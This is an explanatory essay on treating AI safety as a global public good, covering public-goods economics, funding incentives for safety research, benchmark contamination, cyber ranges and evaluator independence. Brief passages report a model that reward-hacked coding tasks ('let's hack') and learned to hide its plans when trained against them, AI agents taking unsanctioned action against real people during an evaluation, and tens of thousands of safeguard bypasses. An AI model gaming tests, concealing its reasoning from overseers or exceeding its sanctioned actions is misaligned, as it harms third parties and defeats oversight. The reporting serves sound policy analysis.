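# Should reducing the risks of advanced AI be treated as a global public good?

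## What a global public good is, and who has called AI safety one

A global public good benefits people in most countries. Nobody can practically withhold it from those who do not pay, and one person's use of it does not leave less for others. A stable climate is the standard example, and the eradication of a disease is another. Economists developed the idea to explain why some things that almost everyone wants are underfunded. Since at least 2016, researchers and then advisers to the United Nations have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, and in particular to AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems.

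The label "global public good" matters for funding decisions. An official at a finance ministry, a foundation or an international body may be asked to fund safety research, evaluation infrastructure or information-integrity tools. Safety research aims to make advanced AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Evaluation infrastructure is the tests, test environments, staff and model access needed to measure what such systems can do and how safe they are. Information-integrity tools help people tell where content came from, or whether it was generated or manipulated. If the applicants call their project a global public good, they are making a fairly exact claim that the official can check.

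### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can practically keep out those who do not pay. Bread, for example, is both rivalrous and excludable. The economist Scott Barrett, who wrote the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives a meteor shower as an example of a good that is neither. One person can watch it without leaving less for others to see, and if a town dims its lights, everyone there sees it better, including those who contributed nothing to the dimming.

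The modern theory of public goods goes back to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). Samuelson wrote of "collective consumption goods", where one person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Goods can be sorted into four kinds by whether they have this property and whether people can be excluded from using them. The everyday examples below come from *Global Public Goods* (Biscaye, Clarke and colleagues, 2016), which adapted a scheme by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The international examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

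| Kind of good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Everyday example | International example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Food | A cross-border oil reserve |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish stocks | Ocean fish stocks |
| Club good | No | Yes | Satellite television | Academic journals |
| Public good | No | No | National defence | A stable climate |

A good can change category. As Barrett points out, a fishery is open to all only until someone enforces a licence system. A scientific finding is non-rival whatever its publisher does, but a subscription fee makes the journal that publishes it a club good. Non-rivalry tends to depend on the good itself, while excludability often depends on what its owner decides and what the law permits.

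Convention determines how widely a good's benefits must spread for it to count as global. Biscaye and colleagues reviewed 89 articles on global public goods and found 17 definitions each used by only one author. The most cited definition, from a 1999 volume Inge Kaul co-edited, requires benefits that are "quasi universal" across countries, population groups and generations.

In everyday speech, people use "public good" even more loosely, to mean the general interest rather than a good that is non-rival and non-excludable. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a call from former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI leaders, uses the term this way. Francisco Sagasti and Keith Bezanson warned in 2001 that confusing the two meanings could misdirect scarce money and hurt the poorest countries most; Ress (2013), in *Global Public Goods, transnational public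 goods*, collected their warning alongside some two dozen definitions. Specialists also misapply the term. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* treats human rights as a global public good because violations distress people everywhere. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, objected that if the distress is the harm, covering up a massacre would also supply the good, perhaps more cheaply.

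### Free riding in numbers

Suppose a safety programme would cost $100 million and be worth $40 million to each of three countries. The total benefit would be $120 million, so the programme is worth doing. But a country that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, and two countries that split the cost would lose $10 million each. No country therefore starts the programme by itself, and all three end up worse off than if they had split the cost.

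A three-way split would cost each country about 33 and leave each about 7 ahead. The deal might hold in so small a group, because a country that withdraws ends the programme and loses its own gain. Similarly, Barrett thinks countries will probably supply all-or-nothing goods whose joint benefit exceeds their cost, provided they coordinate their contributions.

This stops working in larger groups. If ten countries value the programme at 40 each, any three of them can pay for it and still come out ahead, so each has a reason to wait and hope to be among the seven that get it free. Enjoying a good that others paid for while contributing too little or nothing is called free riding. When a good can be provided in small increments, the same problem arises even in a group of three. If every dollar spent brings each country 40 cents of benefit, that dollar is worth $1.20 to the group but only $0.40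 to the country that spends it. Each country therefore does best by spending nothing, whatever the other two do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Within a state, the government can compel people to pay for public goods through taxes. No institution can compel countries to pay in the same way. The United Nations has no power to tax, and states join treaties only if they choose to.

Now suppose one country values the programme at 110 while the other two still value it at 40. That country gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost of 100, so it pays, and the others benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called this a "privileged group". Barrett's example is polio vaccines. The United States stood to gain more from the research than it cost, an American charity paid for it, and the whole world now uses the result. Many tropical diseases do not afflict rich countries, so no country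 has the same incentive to pay for research on them.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that large AI powers might be in this position, since a state could set and enforce safety standards for its own sake and also protect others. They add that great powers acting without coordination may also contribute to a race. If one government already gains more from safety research than the research costs, the case for an international fund to pay for it is weaker. Some case remains, because two governments that each value the programme at 110 may each wait for the other to pay, and a government that pays alone has no reason to do more than serves its own country.

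### How much is enough

For goods that come in larger or smaller amounts, Samuelson's condition tells how much to supply. The amount is right when the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equals the cost of that unit. Write G for the amount of the good, MB for the benefit that one more unit brings to a given country, and MC for what the unit costs:

$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_n(G) = MC(G)$$

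One unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. A private good such as a loaf of bread feeds one household, so only that household has to value it at its price.

A country deciding alone counts only its own benefit. Suppose that when G units exist, one more is worth 10 − G to each of three countries and costs 6. The summed benefit is 30 − 3G, which equals the cost at eight units. A lone country stops at four units, where 10 − G equals 6, and the other two then have no reason to add a fifth. Voluntary supply is therefore half of what it should be, a shortfall economists call underprovision.

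For real goods, these curves have to be estimated. Barrett concedes that the ideal amount of climate mitigation is hard to determine, and that failure is easier to recognise. For AI, someone would have to estimate how much spending another million dollars would lower the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Barrett's five types

The harm from free riding depends on how separate efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett sorted global public goods into five types on this basis. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his scheme to apply it to superintelligent AI.

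| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Does it need shared financing? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a coalition | Asteroid defence | Yes, when countries supply it collectively | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination alone is enough |
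| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Climate change mitigation | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries take part |

The financing column matters most to a funder, because a fund of any size is the wrong tool when the good is mutual restraint.

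Even when money is what a public good needs, a high return does not guarantee funding. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since one country with the disease could have undone the work of all the others. According to Barrett, about $100 million of international assistance produced benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year, a ratio of 459 to 1 at a 3% discount rate. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) owed about a third of that assistance as assessed contributions, which are set by an agreed formula. The rest depended on voluntary gifts and bilateral aid, which Barrett calls "miserly", and the campaign came close to failing.

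AI safety falls into more than one row of the table. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a single best effort, because one successful solution would serve everyone. It classed the problem of keeping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. The analysis assumed that governments would lead development, which its author recognised was untrue of the industry at the time. Companies still build the leading systems, so the incentives it describes apply only partly.

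Blomquist and colleagues also treat technical breakthroughs, for instance in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), as a single best effort. They classify basic monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest link. They place shared standards for safety assessment under aggregate effort and warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. Aggregate effort fits these standards better than Barrett's coordination type, which suits rules that people gain by following when others do, such as driving on the same side of the road, because a developer may gain by skipping an expensive test.

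### The outcome and what produces it

The WHO distinguishes final public goods, which are outcomes such as the eradication of polio, from intermediate ones, such as international health regulations, which help bring those outcomes about. Ress includes the distinction in her collection, and it is badly needed in discussions of AI.

The final good here is a low risk of AI catastrophe, which easily passes both tests. If the risk falls, it falls even for people in countries that contributed nothing, and their safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. The inputs vary. A laboratory can publish a research result or keep it secret, and a test suite can be free to download or available only under contract. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that computing power, research money and skilled people are rivalrous and excludable. Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, which complicates sharing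 them.

A dose of polio vaccine is a private good by both tests, since it protects one child and a clinic can refuse to give it. Governments still have a reason to buy doses for other countries, because eradication, which is a public good, depends on them. Similarly, if reducing AI risk is a public good, a funder has a reason to pay for an input only to the extent that it lowers the risk, and only if it would otherwise go unfunded. A funding proposal therefore needs to show that the input meets both conditions, as well as that the outcome is public.

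### Three claims under one label

People who say that AI safety should be "treated as a global public good" may be making any of three claims.

One reason to call AI safety a global public good is to explain why it is underfunded. A company pays for its own safety measures, but most of the benefit goes to others, so it spends too little. Countries underspend for the same reason. Economists make this argument, and it can be tested against evidence.

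Calling something a global public good can also mean that everyone should have access to it. According to Biscaye and colleagues, Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza widened the definition in this way in 2003. They held that a global public good must be public in consumption, in the distribution of its benefits and in decision-making, with developing countries and non-state groups taking part. Under this definition, whether something is public is largely a policy choice. Blomquist and colleagues similarly write that calling AI safety a global public good would imply universal access to safety knowledge, measures and practices.

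Even if AI safety is a global public good, it does not follow that governments should pay for it. Pollution control is a public good too, and states commonly order industries to pollute less without compensating them. A government could likewise make AI developers bear the cost of their own safety work, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a shared global good may blur the leading developers' responsibility for it. Nor does it follow that everyone should have access to safety research, because badly underfunded research may still produce findings that are too dangerous to publish.

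### Who has used the label

AI Impacts applied the term "global public good" in August 2016 to "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. It wanted to find out which parts of the problem governments would have an incentive to solve.

A Chinese working report on AI safety as global public goods, led from Shanghai and Beijing, appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. The report groups safety with reliability and fairness, and treats knowledge-sharing and the ability to govern AI as goods countries should hold in common.

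Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The scientists reasoned that because the risks are global, it is necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". That conclusion does not follow from the scale of the risks alone, since a risk can be worldwide while the remedies for it stay in private hands. Gardels printed their three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Two of them ask states to agree on emergency preparedness under an international body and to make developers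 demonstrate that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. Only the other calls for funds, which would support independent research on safety and verification and should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

Two weeks later, Bengio co-sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which calls for fostering AI itself, rather than AI safety, as a global public good. Twenty-one researchers and policy experts signed it on 22 September after a meeting at UN headquarters, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The Centre for Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration* lists this goal as one of the declaration's ten principles. It is doubtful that AI meets the economic definition of a public good, because companies sell access to AI systems and governments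 restrict exports of the technology. The principle makes better sense as a claim about who ought to benefit from AI.

In its final report that same month, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI used the term for pooled scientific knowledge. It also proposed a global fund for AI to narrow the divide between countries that have the technology and countries that lack it. A donor could contribute to that fund without paying for any safety research.

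The fullest examination is a paper by Blomquist and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in March 2025 with partners including Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. Its sixteen authors compared seven versions of the framing, in which the proposed public good ranged from technical safety and scientific understanding to human agency and beneficial AI applications. They endorsed none of the seven and cautioned that not every author agreed with every point. One question they left for further research is whether testing frameworks and measures that make AI systems more robust are public goods at all, since patents and trade secrets can keep others from using them.

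## Testing whether safety research is a public good

A research grant pays for salaries and computing time, which lead to a finding if the project succeeds. The official has to test these inputs and the finding separately because they are different kinds of good.

### Findings and inputs

A safety research finding is non-rival, but its owner decides whether it is excludable. A published finding is non-rival and non-excludable, so it is a public good. A finding that a company keeps to itself to protect its commercial lead, or shares with a few partners under contract, is a club good.

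The inputs to safety research, such as computing power and skilled staff, are private goods. Some safety research needs a great deal of computing power because the models are so large (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*), and some governments have started to pay for computing that academics can use. Access to models is scarce too, because a company can refuse to let outsiders study its model and every outside experiment takes up computing power and staff time.

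Scarce access to models also limits who can use a published finding. A paper on how to inspect a model's internal workings may be free to read, but only someone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can apply the method. The public usually benefits only if a developer adopts it.

This makes it harder to say which of Barrett's types safety research belongs to. Technical breakthroughs are a single best effort, as Blomquist and colleagues argued. Refining a breakthrough and checking it on each new generation of models takes many groups, so that work is aggregate effort. Adoption is closer to a weakest link, since one careless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. More research would not have prevented some of the prominent AI incidents in the year to mid-2026, because researchers had known for years how to mitigate incidents of those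 kinds.

### Spillovers and fixed costs

Whether or not safety research is a public good, a funder has reason to add to it only if companies do too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives economic reasons to think they do. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance for leading developers, but one can accept these reasons without accepting that recommendation.

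One reason is spillovers. Economists find them more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other kinds, and AI safety research is mostly intangible. The other reason is that a company pays for research before selling anything, and pays the same amount whether it ends up with a million customers or a billion. Competition divides the customers among companies, so each has fewer from whom to recover the cost.

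Suppose a safety method costs $12 million to develop and would save a company $1 per customer in lawsuits and lost business. There are 30 million customers. A monopolist would gain $30 million and would go ahead. Three companies with 10 million customers each would gain only $10 million apiece, so none would develop the method alone, although it is worth $30 million to the three together. In general, if *n* companies share *N* customers equally, the method saves *s* per customer and developing it costs *F*, a company that counts only its own savings will go ahead only if

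$$\frac{sN}{n} > F$$

whereas the industry gains from one shared effort whenever *sN* is greater than *F*.

A company that could license the method might still profit, since each of its two rivals would pay up to $10 million for it. But rivals don't need a licence if they can learn the method through spillovers, such as from a paper or a former employee. The problem is therefore worst when research is expensive to start and easy to copy.

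There is little evidence to test this theory. Trout looked at research on pollution, where companies also put outsiders at risk. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries did more to control pollution, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, but later work contradicted that finding. Trout infers the shortfall in AI safety research from the nature of the research and does not measure it.

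The argument is also stronger for some kinds of research than others. Trout distinguishes incremental work, which improves established techniques, from exploratory work, which looks for new ones. Companies have done a lot of incremental work, such as refining reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Exploratory work includes attempts to build systems that are safe by design or come with formally verified guarantees, which would need scientific breakthroughs. It is unclear how much of each kind advanced AI will require.

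Trout suspects that the shortage is in exploratory work. A single insurer covering all the major developers would benefit from safety improvements at every one of them, but even it could not be expected to fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. Funding for that work would have to come from governments and foundations.

### What companies pay for anyway

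The main objection is that companies sell reliability, so they have to pay for much safety work themselves. Trout accepts much of this. AI models still present false claims as fact, which discourages customers from using them for high-stakes work such as core banking. A company that solved the problem would have a large advantage over its competitors. In some economic models, companies with very similar products even spend too much on safety, because each tries to take customers from the others. A public grant to reduce false claims could easily pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

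The same goes for much of the work on training models to refuse harmful requests and on robustness, which makes models harder to trick. A company whose model helps a criminal risks lawsuits and bad publicity, and business customers don't want an AI agent that a stranger can hijack with hidden instructions. Developers have made their safeguards much harder to get around, but participants in a 2025 competition still found more than 60,000 ways past those of 19 AI systems.

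These incentives weaken when the victims are not customers and when the disaster is rare. Customers notice frequent errors and can switch to another product, but they cannot see that one company has slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The threat of being sued does not make up for this, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

Trout offers some signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks. News reports describe companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, its only team dedicated to controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, though fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased AI as an example of safety research. None of this shows how much companies spend on safety research, and OpenAI's researchers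 could have continued similar work on other teams.

Companies have little reason to fund basic theory. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up at an international meeting, includes research on corrigible AI agents, which let an authorised person shut them down or change their goals. Some of this research concerns idealised agents and has no obvious connection to a product.

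Developers also underfund methods that will be useful only for future systems, though which methods these are changes over time. Research on how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones once had little commercial use. Developers now use AI to oversee other AI, so they have more reason to fund this research.

Companies also have little to gain from publishing negative results. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo the best protections against tampering. That finding is useful to anyone considering relying on those protections, but a company that sold them would be reluctant to publish it.

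### Do findings spread?

RLHF is the clearest case of a safety method that spread. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017, and Trout cites later refinements such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment. But it is not typical. RLHF also made models more useful, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so competitors had a commercial reason to adopt it. A funder therefore cannot tell from its success whether companies would adopt a method that only made catastrophes less likely.

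A finding from OpenAI is better evidence that companies sometimes give away safety knowledge with no obvious commercial value. Its researchers caught a model cheating on programming tasks and writing "let's hack" in its reasoning. When they trained the model not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. Any developer can now avoid that mistake without paying OpenAI, though companies have less reason to publish negative results like this one than the public would like.

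It is harder to find out what companies withhold, because information they keep secret leaves no public record. Bucknall and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that the press never reported. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that limited transparency makes it difficult for researchers to judge how well developers manage risk. These gaps in safety data do not show that companies are withholding safety methods that others need.

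### What rivals might share

Rivals sometimes share safety technology because each is safer when the other has it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing them was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

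The *Singapore Consensus* applies similar reasoning to AI. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing research or information widely, and compares them to the safety data that Boeing and Airbus share. It names four specific examples:

- thresholds for deciding when a risk is unacceptable;
- some research on dangerous capabilities, such as warning others that a new system could help criminals;
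- records of serious incidents, and the systems for collecting them;
- assessments of how well companies' risk-management frameworks work.

It also mentions certain methods of verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems.

Eight researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, China, Singapore and Canada prepared the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other sources. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it in Singapore in April 2025, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. The drafters revised it over several rounds of comments. They describe no vote or scoring system for choosing the areas of mutual interest, so the list is best read as the participants' informed judgement. The participants took part as individuals and could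 not commit their employers to anything.

When participants from 13 countries met again in May 2026, they added filters that keep child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons out of training data, because the filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such content. They also added risk management for models whose weights anyone can download, common protocols for AI agents, and hardware that can prove a company is keeping its commitments without exposing its secrets.

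The *Singapore Consensus* cites Bucknall and colleagues, but their study supports only part of its list of areas of mutual interest. They examined four dangers of cooperating with a rival: advancing AI capabilities in general, helping the rival catch up, revealing sensitive information, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They found research on verification and on shared protocols less risky than work on infrastructure and evaluations, yet the *Singapore Consensus* includes some risk evaluations in its list. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation for others to study.

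For a funder, whether developers have a mutual interest in research is a different question from whether that research is underprovided. If developers gain by sharing something they already have, they may need a trusted place to share it more than a subsidy. Funding matters when nobody has done the research yet. An area missing from the list can still deserve a grant, because the list doesn't cover who will pay for the work.

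### Testing an interpretability method

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. In some cases, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, they can tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true or false. Suppose a university group asks for $3 million to develop such a method into one that can detect when a model is being deceptive, and promises to publish the results.

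The published method would be non-rival and non-excludable. The $3 million would buy private goods, mainly researchers' time and computing power. The group could experiment on downloadable models without anyone's permission, but it would need the company's consent to look inside a closed one. After publication, the company would still decide whether anybody could use the method on that model.

If the method reduced false answers, users would benefit and the developer would have a better product. Everyone would benefit if it exposed a dangerous system in time. Finding the method depends on the single best effort, while keeping it working on new models takes continued effort from many groups. The method would protect the public from a deceptive system only if that system's developer used it.

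Companies would probably pay for part of this work. Some already use interpretability to help check their models, and all of them want fewer false answers. They have less reason to test whether the method would still work on a much more capable system that was trying to defeat it, or to disclose publicly that it wouldn't.

The method might also be no better than questioning the model and examining its answers. The *Singapore Consensus* lists beating such simpler techniques as a goal interpretability researchers are still working towards. A method that fails to beat them has little value, even though it is still a public good by the economic definition.

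The official could therefore offer less than the full $3 million, to cover the comparison with simpler techniques and the tests on harder cases. The group would have to publish the results even if the method fails. Companies can pay to adapt the method to their own products. If the project depends on a closed model, the group should have written agreement from the company that owns it before receiving the money.

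## Testing whether evaluation infrastructure is a public good

Evaluating a model requires a method, software, a set of test questions or tasks, and access to the model. A proposal to fund "evaluation infrastructure" may cover all of these, but only some of them are public goods.

| Part | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and software, once released | No | No | Public good |
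| Results, once published | No | No | Public good |
| Published test questions | Yes, since models may train on them | No | Common-pool resource |
| Secret test questions | Hardly, while every holder keeps the secret | Yes | Club good |
| Access to a closed model | Yes, since it takes up the company's staff and computing power | Yes | Private good |

Software is the easiest part of evaluation infrastructure to classify as a public good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. AISI has since added Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. Anyone can use these tools for free, though they still have to pay for the computing and labour needed to run a test.

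Results are public only if the evaluator publishes them in enough detail to be useful. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the federal innovation department. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87% may therefore be no better, but a reader who sees only the two scores could easily conclude that it is.

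Developers control access to closed models, so money alone does not ensure that evaluators can test them. Eight developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the UK institute check their products before launch, but The Logic reported in 2024 that the institute had trouble getting access.

### Why tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI assembled the set from an older collection in 2024, and developers widely adopted it as a measure of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

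Part of the reason was that models had evidently seen some of the test material in training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem.

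One evaluator can run a published test without stopping another from running it, but a developer that trains on the questions spoils the test for everybody. This weakens the claim that tests are non-rival and makes published questions a common-pool resource, like ocean fish. A developer can train on the questions by accident, because text from popular open-source projects is hard to keep out of training data.

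SWE-bench Verified also had faults unrelated to exposure. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model could not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automatic tests rejected correct fixes. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84% on the full set, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less exposure. The best scores on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. More careful checking can prevent such faults, but it can't undo the exposure of published questions.

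Evaluators can protect questions by withholding them. The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large proportion, because a developer could use even a partial release to generate similar questions for training. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, and it makes their own measurements less precise. With only a quarter of the questions, their margin of error is about twice as wide.

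Secret test questions are also harder to share than they seem. Giving them to another institute costs almost nothing, but it makes them likely to leak and lose their value sooner. Suppose each institute that holds a test has a 5% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If two institutes hold the test, it has about a 90% chance of staying secret for a year. If ten hold it, the chance falls to about 60%.

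### What a simulated company network measures

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks it uses to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack without human help. In December 2026 it reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness that the designers had planted for models to find. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

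According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what they will do for public users. The results do not show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

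OpenAI benefited from the test because the results supported its decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organisations to reassess their resilience. A bank in Brazil can act on the same warning without paying for the test, and the warning remains just as useful to a bank in Britain. The published result is therefore a global public good, even though one government paid for the range and one company supplied the models.

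The cost pattern favours sharing. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra then cost $168 in model usage, so twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000. If a range costs *F* to build and *c* to run on each model, and *m* models go through it before it stops being informative, then

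$$\text{cost per model} = \frac{F}{m} + c$$

If *F* is $1 million and *c* is $2,000, a range that lasts for 50 models costs $22,000 per model, while one that lasts for two costs $502,000 per model. Anyone budgeting for a test therefore has to estimate both what it will cost to build and how many models it will last for.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. The models solved it the first time AISI tested them because they had become too capable for it, not because they had been exposed to it before. The range can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, but it can still show when weaker ones catch up. That matters because AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

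### Who supplies evaluation, and with what money

AISI, which the UK government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems within about two years. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) gives its budget in October 2024 as £100 million and that of its US counterpart as $10 million. Both figures are now out of date. The UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is an increase over an unstated period, not an annual budget, so it cannot be compared directly with the US figure.

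The US centre has had much less funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11.0 million for fiscal 2026 and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. Gates and Szakal work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the centre. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

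More money would not guarantee more public information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The UK coordinates the network, which completed its first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. The guide covers how outside evaluators should choose and run automated tests. It does not cover how to build new tests, and it leaves tests of AI agents and of safeguards to other guidance.

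The network has therefore mainly produced shared methods so far, which are easy to copy. Its members also cooperate in smaller groups. For example, the UK and US institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of a model called Kimi K3.

Non-profits and companies supply evaluation too. Some, such as the non-profit Epoch AI, publish scores and review the tests themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". Others supply evaluation to governments. The company Scale AI created a chemistry test, DualChem, through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Independent evaluators get money from donors, government contracts and grants, and the developers whose models they test.

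### When developers choose and pay their evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to judge that developer's model leniently. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. Evaluators may also own shares in a developer or hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management, but they do not show that AI evaluators have been biased in the same way.

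Under one proposal, leading developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum standards for evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

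Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which comes to $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The larger contribution alone would be more than four times the US centre's 2026 budget. Donations could add to the fund, though Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to sustain evaluation by itself.

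Pooling developers' payments in a fund would break the direct link between each developer and its evaluator's income. But a developer that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could still delay or refuse access to its model. Developers as a group might also prefer lenient evaluators, so a lot would depend on who appointed the fund's managers. If contributions were voluntary, some developers might free-ride on the others' payments.

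A legal requirement for audits gives auditors a steady source of work. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor's independence still depends on who selects and pays it, and an audit of a company may not include new tests of its models.

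The law also changes what a funder should pay for. If developers have to buy audits anyway, a grant for the same audits would mostly save them money. The grant would be better spent on methods that any auditor can adopt, or on tests that the law doesn't require. People outside Illinois could also benefit from the audits, since companies sell the same models in many places, but they would learn little from findings that stayed confidential.

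### One evaluator or many

There is a good case for having only a few evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. Every government can learn what a model can do from one sound result, so such evaluation is close to what Barrett called a single best effort. If ten countries each built their own version of Zero Energy, they would pay for the same five months of work ten times, and developers would have to support ten sets of visitors.

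The tests themselves can be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its security. An institute with less money and experience might contain such agents less well, and the people harmed could be in another country.

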